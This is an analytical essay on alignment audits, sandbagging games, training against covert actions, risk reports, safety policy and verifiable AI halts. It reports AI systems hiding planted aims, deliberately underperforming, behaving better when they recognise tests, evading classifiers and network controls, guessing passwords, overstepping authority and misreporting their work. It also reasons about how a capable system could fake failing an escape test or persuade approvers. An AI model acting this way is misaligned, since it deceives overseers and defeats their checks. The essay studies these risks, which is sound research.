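The teams also had the advantage of knowing there was something to find, whereas someone auditing an ordinary model doesn't know whether it has a hidden aim, or when to stop looking. And the model was not superhuman. It concealed its aim because people had trained it to, and that training left gaps. One technique from the study has a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) explain in *AuditBench* that this may bring out knowledge the model has learned to withhold in its replies.

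### More planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues tried the same kind of audit on 56 models. They made each one by training Llama 3.3, a model that Meta lets anyone download, to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

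The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each target and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a further model judged whether any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool had another model write many varied passages for the target to continue, and raised success to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examined or altered the target's internal activity did less well. One, meant to push the target towards honesty, cut success to 22.3 per cent.

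Success also depended on how the target had learned its behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker concealment training. The tool helped only modestly when models had learned from examples of the behaviour, and the stronger concealment training removed most of that gain. The model in the 2025 experiment was also trained on documents about its quirks, which probably made it easier to audit. If ordinary training gave a model a bad goal, there might be no documents describing it.

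A stronger auditor might do better, since Haiku is a small model and sometimes ignored or misread good evidence from a tool. But all 56 targets had something to hide, so the study does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that had nothing to hide.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) counted false accusations. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one can. A team of three or four people prepared several models, some of which sandbagged, and chose tasks to make detection difficult. A second team of about the same size had to identify the sandbaggers. To win outright, it had to be at least 90 per cent confident about each sandbagger and no more than 50 per cent confident that any innocent model was sandbagging. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for legibility, which is roughly a test of whether a regulator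 could follow it.

The second team could not reliably distinguish models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, from those that were not. Some sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat tests that looked only at answers. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a jump in the score did not prove sandbagging.

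### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, one of the evaluators that OpenAI signed up in November 2026, published a study of models that nobody had deliberately taught to hide an aim. It measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about principles against such conduct before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

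The researchers did not claim that the thirtyfold reduction solved the problem. After the training, the models' written reasoning more often noted that they were probably being tested, though nobody had programmed them to recognise tests, as Volkswagen had programmed its cars. When the researchers varied the models' awareness of being tested, covert actions became rarer in models that believed they were in a test and more common in those that did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the test, and the study could not establish how much. OpenAI also acknowledged that training a model not to scheme might teach it to scheme more carefully.

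Researchers disagree about how much this undermines alignment tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Dan Selsam of OpenAI, who fears that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the settings researchers test, but he sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. Both could be right, since Mallen is describing current models and Selsam is worried about where they are heading.

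### The verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on a model's tests, when they release the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low".

Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated behavioural audit, described in its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 5. An investigator model sets up a simulated situation, plays the user, supplies tools and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Anthropic ran about 3,200 of these sessions for each model, using about 1,600 scenario descriptions. A judge model scored the behaviour on several dozen dimensions. The scores depend on the mix of scenarios, so Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

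Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). This result is relative to earlier models and doesn't show that Opus 5.5 met an absolute standard. Anthropic had broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but acknowledged that the testing "still has limits".

The Opus 5 card also used evidence from outside the simulated scenarios. Anthropic had an older model summarise about one and a half million episodes from the last phase of training. Anthropic saw no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals, but it did find that the model often gave confident answers that its own reasoning did not support. When Anthropic monitored use inside the company, it found that the model had tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per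 cent of completions, or fewer than 100 in every million. In a rarer kind of incident, an early version accidentally lost its login to a service and guessed common passwords to get back in. Anthropic concluded that the model did such things to finish the user's task, not to pursue an aim of its own.

Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than three earlier Anthropic models did, and Anthropic does not know why. It may have recognised tests less often, or only mentioned them less often. Anthropic analysed the model's internal activity and found some cases where it seemed to be thinking about a grader without writing so. In one of these cases, no grader was involved, and the model had used a forbidden method to fetch a web page without telling the user.

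Claude models investigated, judged and summarised much of this evidence, so they may share blind spots with the model under test. Anthropic also had another Claude model, Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. The comparison showed that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaved when directing other AI agents, and Anthropic revised it.

An outside opinion on a model's goals would help, but outside evaluators do not always examine them. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and looked at whether it could greatly speed up AI research. Its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it, includes no assessment of the model's alignment.

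### The argument behind the verdict

The "low" rating comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which builds an argument from eight claims. Three of them matter most here:

- Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities;
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is "very unlikely";
- if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

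For the worst case, Anthropic is more confident in its models' goals than in its restraints on them. This counts somewhat against the idea that institutions prefer restraints, though Anthropic wrote the argument itself and regulators don't have to accept it.

Four arguments support the "very unlikely" rating, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad models, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and the alignment assessment. Each argument alone leads Anthropic only to "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But if models were good at hiding bad aims, both the record of earlier models and the assessment of the new one could be misleading. The two arguments about training are more independent, because they do not rely only on how the finished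 model behaves.

These audits are also closer to how engineers in other industries argue that a system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for AI that call a system safe because its developer found nothing wrong at deployment. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and flying it without a crash is only part of the evidence.

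Anthropic's argument depends on its models not being too good at deception. In an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it did not believe the model's deception abilities rose "to the level of invalidating our evidence". A superhuman system would by definition fail this condition, so the argument could not apply to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, supported that model's release but thought Anthropic's process was already breaking down and would not reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

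Anthropic rated the risk "very low" when it released Opus 5 in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that it raised its rating to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Three weeks later Opus 5.5 achieved the best audit scores yet, but the rating stayed at "low".

### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

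On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

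Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. It had become less prone to what Jain called laziness, meaning giving up when a task gets hard. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that reliably stayed within bounds.

OpenAI therefore held back a product launch, at least for a time, because of how a model tended to behave. No law required this, and OpenAI did not give a missing restraint as the reason. But it did not have to work out what the model was aiming at, because inaccurate reports to users were reason enough to hold it back, whether they came from an aim to deceive or from something more like carelessness. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since customers are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

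OpenAI set the threshold itself, and outsiders cannot check where it is. A poor result also does not always stop a release. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers.

### Why passing proves less than failing

A failed alignment test gives a developer a reason to stop, but a passed one does not show that the model has good goals. Suppose people think there is a one in ten chance that a model has a harmful hidden aim. An audit finds such an aim, if it exists, with probability d, and wrongly accuses 1 per cent of harmless models. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the aim even though the audit found nothing is

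0.1 × (1 − d) / [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9 × 0.99]

The first three values of d in the table are success rates from Sheshadri and colleagues' study. The last is an invented value for a model that usually recognises the audit and behaves well during it.

| Chance that the audit finds a real hidden aim (d) | Chance of a hidden aim after a pass | Chance of a hidden aim after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
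| 86.6% | 1.5% | 91% |
| 58.0% | 4.5% | 87% |
| 35.5% | 6.8% | 80% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 36% |

At the best tool's overall detection rate of 58 per cent, a failed audit raises the estimate from 10 to 87 per cent, while a pass lowers it to 4.5 per cent. If the model recognises the audit, a pass provides almost no evidence. In practice, nobody knows the detection rate, d, for a new model. Researchers can measure it only on models whose aims they already know, which so far means models whose aims they planted.

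Repeating an audit with the same method has limited value, because methods differ in which behaviours they detect. Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor, using ordinary conversation, found a planted behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found excessive deference to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from a different auditing program, it found deference in 41 runs but the animal welfare behaviour in only 37. Using several methods helps, but repeated audits will still miss any behaviour that none of the methods can reveal.

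A pass is even weaker evidence if the developer retrained the model after an earlier failure. The retraining may have removed the bad goal, or only the signs the test detects. If OpenAI retrained GPT-6.1 Astra until it passed the same tests, outsiders would need new tests to find out which had happened.

Regulators can still use failures, for instance by enforcing a limit on dishonest answers like the one xAI set itself. Outsiders can therefore often refute a goal-based claim, even though they cannot yet confirm one. This weakens the idea that institutions avoid such claims because nobody can check them. The inability to confirm them may still explain why institutions hesitate to accept them as proof that a system is safe.

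### Do restraint tests have the same problem?

Tests of a model's restraints also prove more when the restraints fail. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training got round controls meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The breach proved that the network restriction had a hole, but months without a breach would not have proved that the restriction was secure.

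When a system is less capable than its testers, passing a restraint test is much stronger evidence of safety than passing an alignment test. A model may behave better when it is being inspected, but a network block works the same either way, and skilled testers will probably find any way around it that a less capable system could.

If the system is more capable than the testers, it may find escape routes they did not list, so their own failure to get out proves little. They could ask the system to try to escape, and a successful escape would be very informative. But a failed attempt would not show that the restraint works unless the system had really tried, and a system that wanted to escape later would have a reason to fail now. The restraint test would then have the same weakness as an alignment test.

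Training only partly solves this problem. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct demonstration was enough to bring out a model's hidden ability. But to demonstrate an escape, testers would have to know a way out already, and they would presumably have closed it. Training therefore can't bring out an escape that only the system has thought of.

Restraints still have the advantage that engineers can give reasons for trusting them that don't depend on test results, as aircraft designers do. If a computer has no network hardware, a remote attacker cannot reach it over the network, however clever the attacker is. Nobody can yet give a comparable reason for trusting the goals a model has learned in training. But the reasoning about hardware holds only if the system cannot persuade an employee to install network hardware.

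## What adoption by an institution is evidence of

The AI cases include rules that institutions adopted, a bill that a governor vetoed, a lawsuit, and a launch that a company called off. The table compares them on the same five questions. Its last column gives the closest thing to evidence that anyone offered about systems stronger than their overseers.

| Case | What someone checks | Who checks | Sanction | Stated reason | Closest evidence on stronger systems |
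| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Weight security, resistance to jailbreaks | Anthropic and testers it invites | None from outside | Could not rule out a dangerous ability | Attacks by human testers |
| EU Code | Security measures, test samples, risk arguments | Evaluators the company finds, then the AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | Precaution under uncertainty | None, but companies must forecast the next risk tier |
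| SB 1047 (vetoed) | All duties, including the ban on unreasonably risky release | Yearly auditor | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation | Veto: the size threshold did not match the danger | None in the veto message |
| SB 53 | Whether the company publishes and follows its plan | The state, with help from whistleblowers | Up to $1 million | Consistent reporting | None |
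| SB 315 | The same, plus internal controls | Auditor the company pays | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Public trust | None |
| White House Accord | Whether controls operate as intended | Internal team, outside auditor, directors | None | Confidence in the technology | None |
| OpenAI's evaluator agreements | Training, model behaviour, monitoring | Four outside organisations | None published | Keeping the accord's promise | Results still to come |
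| California's suit | Whether OpenAI's conduct matched its assurances | A court | Penalties and court orders | Danger to the public | The July breach |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether the model kept within its authority | OpenAI | Release withheld | The model missed OpenAI's bar | Tests of that model |

Most of these checks cover what a company wrote or did, but those under the EU Code, under OpenAI's agreements and in the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra cover a model's own tendencies. The outsiders who test for these tendencies cannot stop a release, though the European Commission could.

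In most rows, the company also chooses the checker or does the checking itself. Sanctions vary much more, from nothing to a share of worldwide turnover. An institution that wanted proof would normally want somebody to act on it, so a missing sanction is evidence against the checkability thesis, but only weak evidence, because directors, customers and insurers can act on an audit even when there is no fine.

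### Stated reasons and inferred ones

No institution in these cases has said that it chose a rule because outsiders could check it. OpenAI came close when it left some tendencies out of its thresholds because nobody could yet measure them rigorously, and so did California's legislators when they asked for definitions that outsiders could verify. The accord's signatories came closer still, almost explicitly asking for assurance. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, they wrote that the four layers together would let companies, customers and the public trust the models to work as planned.

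The accord's vagueness about auditors gives some reason to doubt that assurance was the signatories' aim. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not say who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different rigour. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On that reading, the companies offered audits they could control in the hope of avoiding rules imposed on them. This is an inference about motive, and the signatories did write that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

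A White House executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the public cannot check because the government kept it confidential. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials may be able to check a great deal under this framework, so it is not a clean counterexample to the claim that institutions favour what they can check. It does show that a rule can be checkable for the government but not for anyone else.

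An insider's account supports the view that California's laws followed what companies were already doing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in a post called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, in his experience of policy discussions, officials care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without unduly slowing the industry, and that it is much easier for regulation to require what developers already do. He works for a developer, but he took part in the conversations he describes, so his account is better evidence of motive than guesses from the text of a statute.

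In his account of the ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the written policy put pressure on them, and that a declared goal helped many busy teams work toward the same end. He does not mention proof to outsiders as a motive. So a company can want clear, testable targets for its own management, even when no regulator is involved.

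The lawsuit fits the checkability thesis best in its form, because lawyers have to plead what they can prove, and a broken assurance is easier to prove than a bad aim. Rob Bonta's own explanation was about danger and blame. He told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over its chatbot, alleging among other things that it pretends to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable users. Those states will need to prove what the chatbot did and what harm followed, and they can try to do so without a theory of its aims.

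On this evidence, checkability explains the form and precision of safety rules better than it explains why institutions adopt them. Feasibility and the desire to avoid harsher rules explain adoption at least as well. OpenAI's evaluator agreements and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fit the thesis worst, because both concern what a model tends to do.

### How far adoption should move an estimate

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance (an invented figure) that current kinds of restraint would hold against a superhuman system, and then learns that an institution has adopted them. How much this should change their estimate depends on how likely the institution was to adopt the restraints if they would hold, compared with how likely it was if they would not.

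An institution that adopts whatever it can check might adopt the restraints with probability 0.90 if they would hold and 0.85 if they would not. The small difference allows for some contact with reality. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is

0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.27 / 0.865 ≈ 0.31

Learning that an institution has adopted a restraint raises the probability that the restraint works by about one percentage point. If institutions dropped restraints that had failed, they would adopt bad ones less often, and adoption would be stronger evidence.

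| Kind of institution | Chance of adopting restraints that would hold | Chance of adopting restraints that would fail | Estimate after adoption | Estimate after refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopts what it can check | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Has learned something from weaker systems | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Has learned from failures against superhuman systems | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

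No institution can be in the bottom row yet, because nobody has watched restraints fail against a superhuman system and then changed the rules. Whether any belongs in the middle row depends on how much we can learn about stronger systems from escapes like the one in July. People who accept the Friendly AI doctrine would disagree with security engineers about that.

When an institution adopts nearly every safety claim it can check, its refusals are stronger evidence than its adoptions. Newsom's veto looks like a refusal but should not count as evidence either way, because he objected to the threshold and not to the restraints.

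Six adoptions by the least discriminating kind of institution would raise 0.30 to about 0.38 if each institution decided independently, but these institutions did not. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of voluntary company safety policies in 2023, partly to test practices that regulators could later require. Anthropic (2026) says the principles behind companies' voluntary standards helped to inform early AI policy, including the laws in California and New York and the EU Code. If a legislator copies the framework of a company that followed METR's outline, the legislator's vote is almost no evidence beyond what METR knew in 2023.

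The evidence an institution cites is more informative than the number of adopters. Once a reader has the test results that persuaded a regulator, the regulator's decision adds no information about whether the restraints hold. But if federal reviewers tested a model thoroughly in private and then restricted it, outsiders would learn something from the restriction, because they could not see the results themselves. How much they learned would depend on whether the reviewers had responded to the tests or to a deadline, which the public cannot find out while the framework is confidential.

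An institution's statements against its own interest are also stronger evidence than its adoptions. Anthropic gains by appearing able to protect its models, but in February 2026 it wrote that the strongest safeguards in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's view that nobody could yet reach SL5. A company would be unlikely to say this if it could build such safeguards, so the admission should lower an outsider's estimate of how well Anthropic can protect its models by much more than the adoption of ASL-3 should raise it, at least for protection against the most capable states.

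### Two mistaken conclusions

The spread of these rules does not show that the goals-not-restraints doctrine is wrong or out of date. Regulators on two continents, several legislatures and the leading companies have all chosen restraints, but the doctrine makes a prediction about superhuman systems, and none of these institutions tested a restraint on one. Many of them were not even thinking about such systems. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) recommends promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will add that protection", and gives as an advantage that adopting them does not require agreement on whether major AI risks are imminent. This makes the commitments politically useful, but it also means that signing one does not reveal what the signer believes about superhuman systems.

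Supporters of the doctrine may make the opposite mistake and treat the checkability explanation as proof that restraints fail. Drivers often wear seat belts because the police can see whether they do, and seat belts still save lives. The Massachusetts boiler rules were also checkable, and at least some of them dealt with real faults. If an institution would have adopted a restraint whether or not it worked, the adoption is not evidence either way.

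In the example, an observer who wrongly assumed that institutions had learned from failures would have raised her estimate from 0.30 to 0.66. When she discovers that they adopt whatever they can check, she should lower it to 0.31. Lowering it further, say to 0.10, would require evidence about the restraints themselves, such as agents repeatedly finding ways out that good engineers had looked for and missed.

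### Checkability as a technical merit

Defenders of current policy have a good argument that checkability is part of what makes a safety measure useful, rather than the bureaucratic convenience it has looked like so far. Somebody has to decide whether to switch a system on, and that person can act only on what they have reason to believe. If a system has good goals but nobody can verify them, those goals can't inform the decision.

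Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has built ten models and that seven of them have good goals, but no test can identify them. It must release all ten, including three dangerous ones, or none. If it can instead test containment reliably and finds that four are securely contained, it can run those four and keep the rest switched off. Fewer models are safe this way, but the company knows which ones they are.

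I find this reply convincing against anyone who would rely on a model's goals without a way to verify them. It is weaker against the doctrine itself, because a supporter can agree that an unverified goal gives no assurance and conclude that nobody should build the system yet. And it supports checkable restraints only if the check measures what matters.

For present systems, what gets checked is still fairly close to the actual danger. After the July breach, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments. The accord's clause against hacking also looks like a response to that summer's events, although the signatories did not say so. People can improve checkable restraints in this way because they can see when the restraints fail.

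A check can remain accurate but stop being useful against a superhuman system. For example, the system could persuade both of the employees whose approval it needs, and audits would still find the approval log in order. Checkability is a merit, but it becomes less valuable as systems get better at getting around whatever the check does not cover.

Feedback can arrive too late. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high.

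### Karnofsky's case for starting early

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for adopting rules while they are still immature. Nuclear regulators can quantify a limited set of events that would damage a reactor core, and drug regulators can run trials against defined measures of health. Nobody can do either for the dangers of future AI systems, because those systems don't exist yet. Well-grounded answers may be out of reach until dangerous systems exist, and risk management in other industries took decades to mature.

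Karnofsky proposes treating safety rules as software companies treat products, by releasing an early version, finding out what is wrong with it and improving it. He concedes that the companies' commitments were vague and poorly justified, but he thinks the likely alternative was waiting to manage the risks until they became much clearer, not making more rigorous commitments. Critics should therefore ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them. Governments find revision harder because each change to a law is a new political fight, so he suggests that they set high-level requirements, such as third-party audits, and leave the details to companies. Illinois later passed a law that roughly does this. Karnofsky disclosed in the article that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and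 OpenAI through her.

If he is right, adoption is how an institution starts to collect evidence, so it need not reflect evidence the institution already has. Critics who attack a first version for lacking proof would be mistaken, and so would supporters who cite its adoption as proof.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, wrote in February 2026 about what he had learned from the two years since the company put this approach into its policy. He thinks the policy made the models harder to jailbreak for a few dangerous uses than they would otherwise have been. He is less sure about security, where the focus on weights may have drawn effort away from many duller improvements. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which measured and unmeasured work compete for effort, except that here both kinds of work were security.

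Most importantly, Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the abilities that would put them over the higher thresholds, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one, its own policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone, at great cost. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the same incentive. When a measurement can trigger a severe penalty, the people doing it have a reason to get a convenient answer. Anthropic replaced the hard commitments with public goals that it grades itself on and regular reports on the level of risk. According to GovAI's paper, its main justification was a collective action problem, since a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful ones.

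Critics saw version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a retreat. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, who had talked to many Anthropic employees, recalled them describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky answers that he always regarded the original as a first version, and that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons but not hard to change any policy for any reason.

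Both sides are arguing about whether the revision was legitimate, but what prompted it matters more for judging whether restraints work. Anthropic's lessons were mostly about cost and politics, including which safeguards were affordable, which measurements were ambiguous and how little governments were doing. A company that revises its rules whenever they prove too expensive will end up with affordable rules, but whether they are also effective depends on whether failures prompt revisions as strongly as costs do. Jailbreaks do, because outsiders keep finding them and the company pays for the reports. Failures in a system that seeks power may not, since Karnofsky himself writes that some key risks may not emerge until AI is highly advanced, which would make them hard to study and fix beforehand.

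### A halt that inspectors could verify

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had a different name when Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* there, has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. They expect that humanity could not recover from a misaligned superintelligence, so releasing an early version and improving it is not an option for that danger.

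Nearly everything in the proposal is checkable:

- The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
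- Inspectors would have physical access to the chips, at least at first, to see what their owners used them for.

Scher and colleagues say openly that their reason for this is that the parties do not trust each other, and each would assume the other was hiding chips. None of the institutions in the table gave checkability as its motive so plainly, and Scher and colleagues themselves work in the tradition of the doctrine.

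Scher and colleagues can consistently support these restraints, because the doctrine distrusts restraints on a system smarter than its overseers, and these apply to developers, who are no smarter than the inspectors. Human attackers can try a fair sample of the methods that human cheats might use, so the argument about unlisted routes has much less force. Scher and colleagues remain sceptical about restraining the systems themselves. Some hope that early human-level AIs could do the research needed to align later ones, but those AIs would have to be aligned already or controllable enough to yield useful work. Scher and colleagues think each condition unlikely on its face, and doubt that anyone could obtain justified confidence in either. In raising that doubt, they appeal to assurance, much as defenders of checkable restraints do.

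Unlike ideas, chips are expensive, specialised and easy to count. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train when the halt began would take 10²² a little over four years later, and nobody would need permission to train it. They therefore want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and to verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. Such a ban is still much harder to check than a warehouse of chips. A follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), addresses verification but leaves open which research to prohibit.

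Checks on computing would also weaken over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival countries and finds that they can sustain it as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from cooperating. As computing power grows, a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In one worked example, the pause is sustainable until month 18.9. Safety research that both sides match and verify extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These numbers depend on the example's assumptions, but a pause lasting decades would have to overcome the pressure Gan describes, and slowing the growth of computing power is one of the few ways to do that.

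The halt meets the feedback condition only in part. Inspectors could learn from small violations, such as an unregistered cluster of chips, and tighten the rules, but a secret project that succeeded might leave nobody able to learn from it and tighten them. Scher and colleagues compensate with low thresholds and several overlapping sources of information, but say it is hard to predict how well the measures would work.

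The conditions for ending the halt may include a years-long record of solving alignment-related problems and an established consensus that the methods work. Researchers would have to build that record on systems weaker than those the halt prevents. Even a sincere and well-informed consensus would then depend on an argument that success with weaker systems carries over to stronger ones, and the people lifting the halt would need to judge that argument for themselves.
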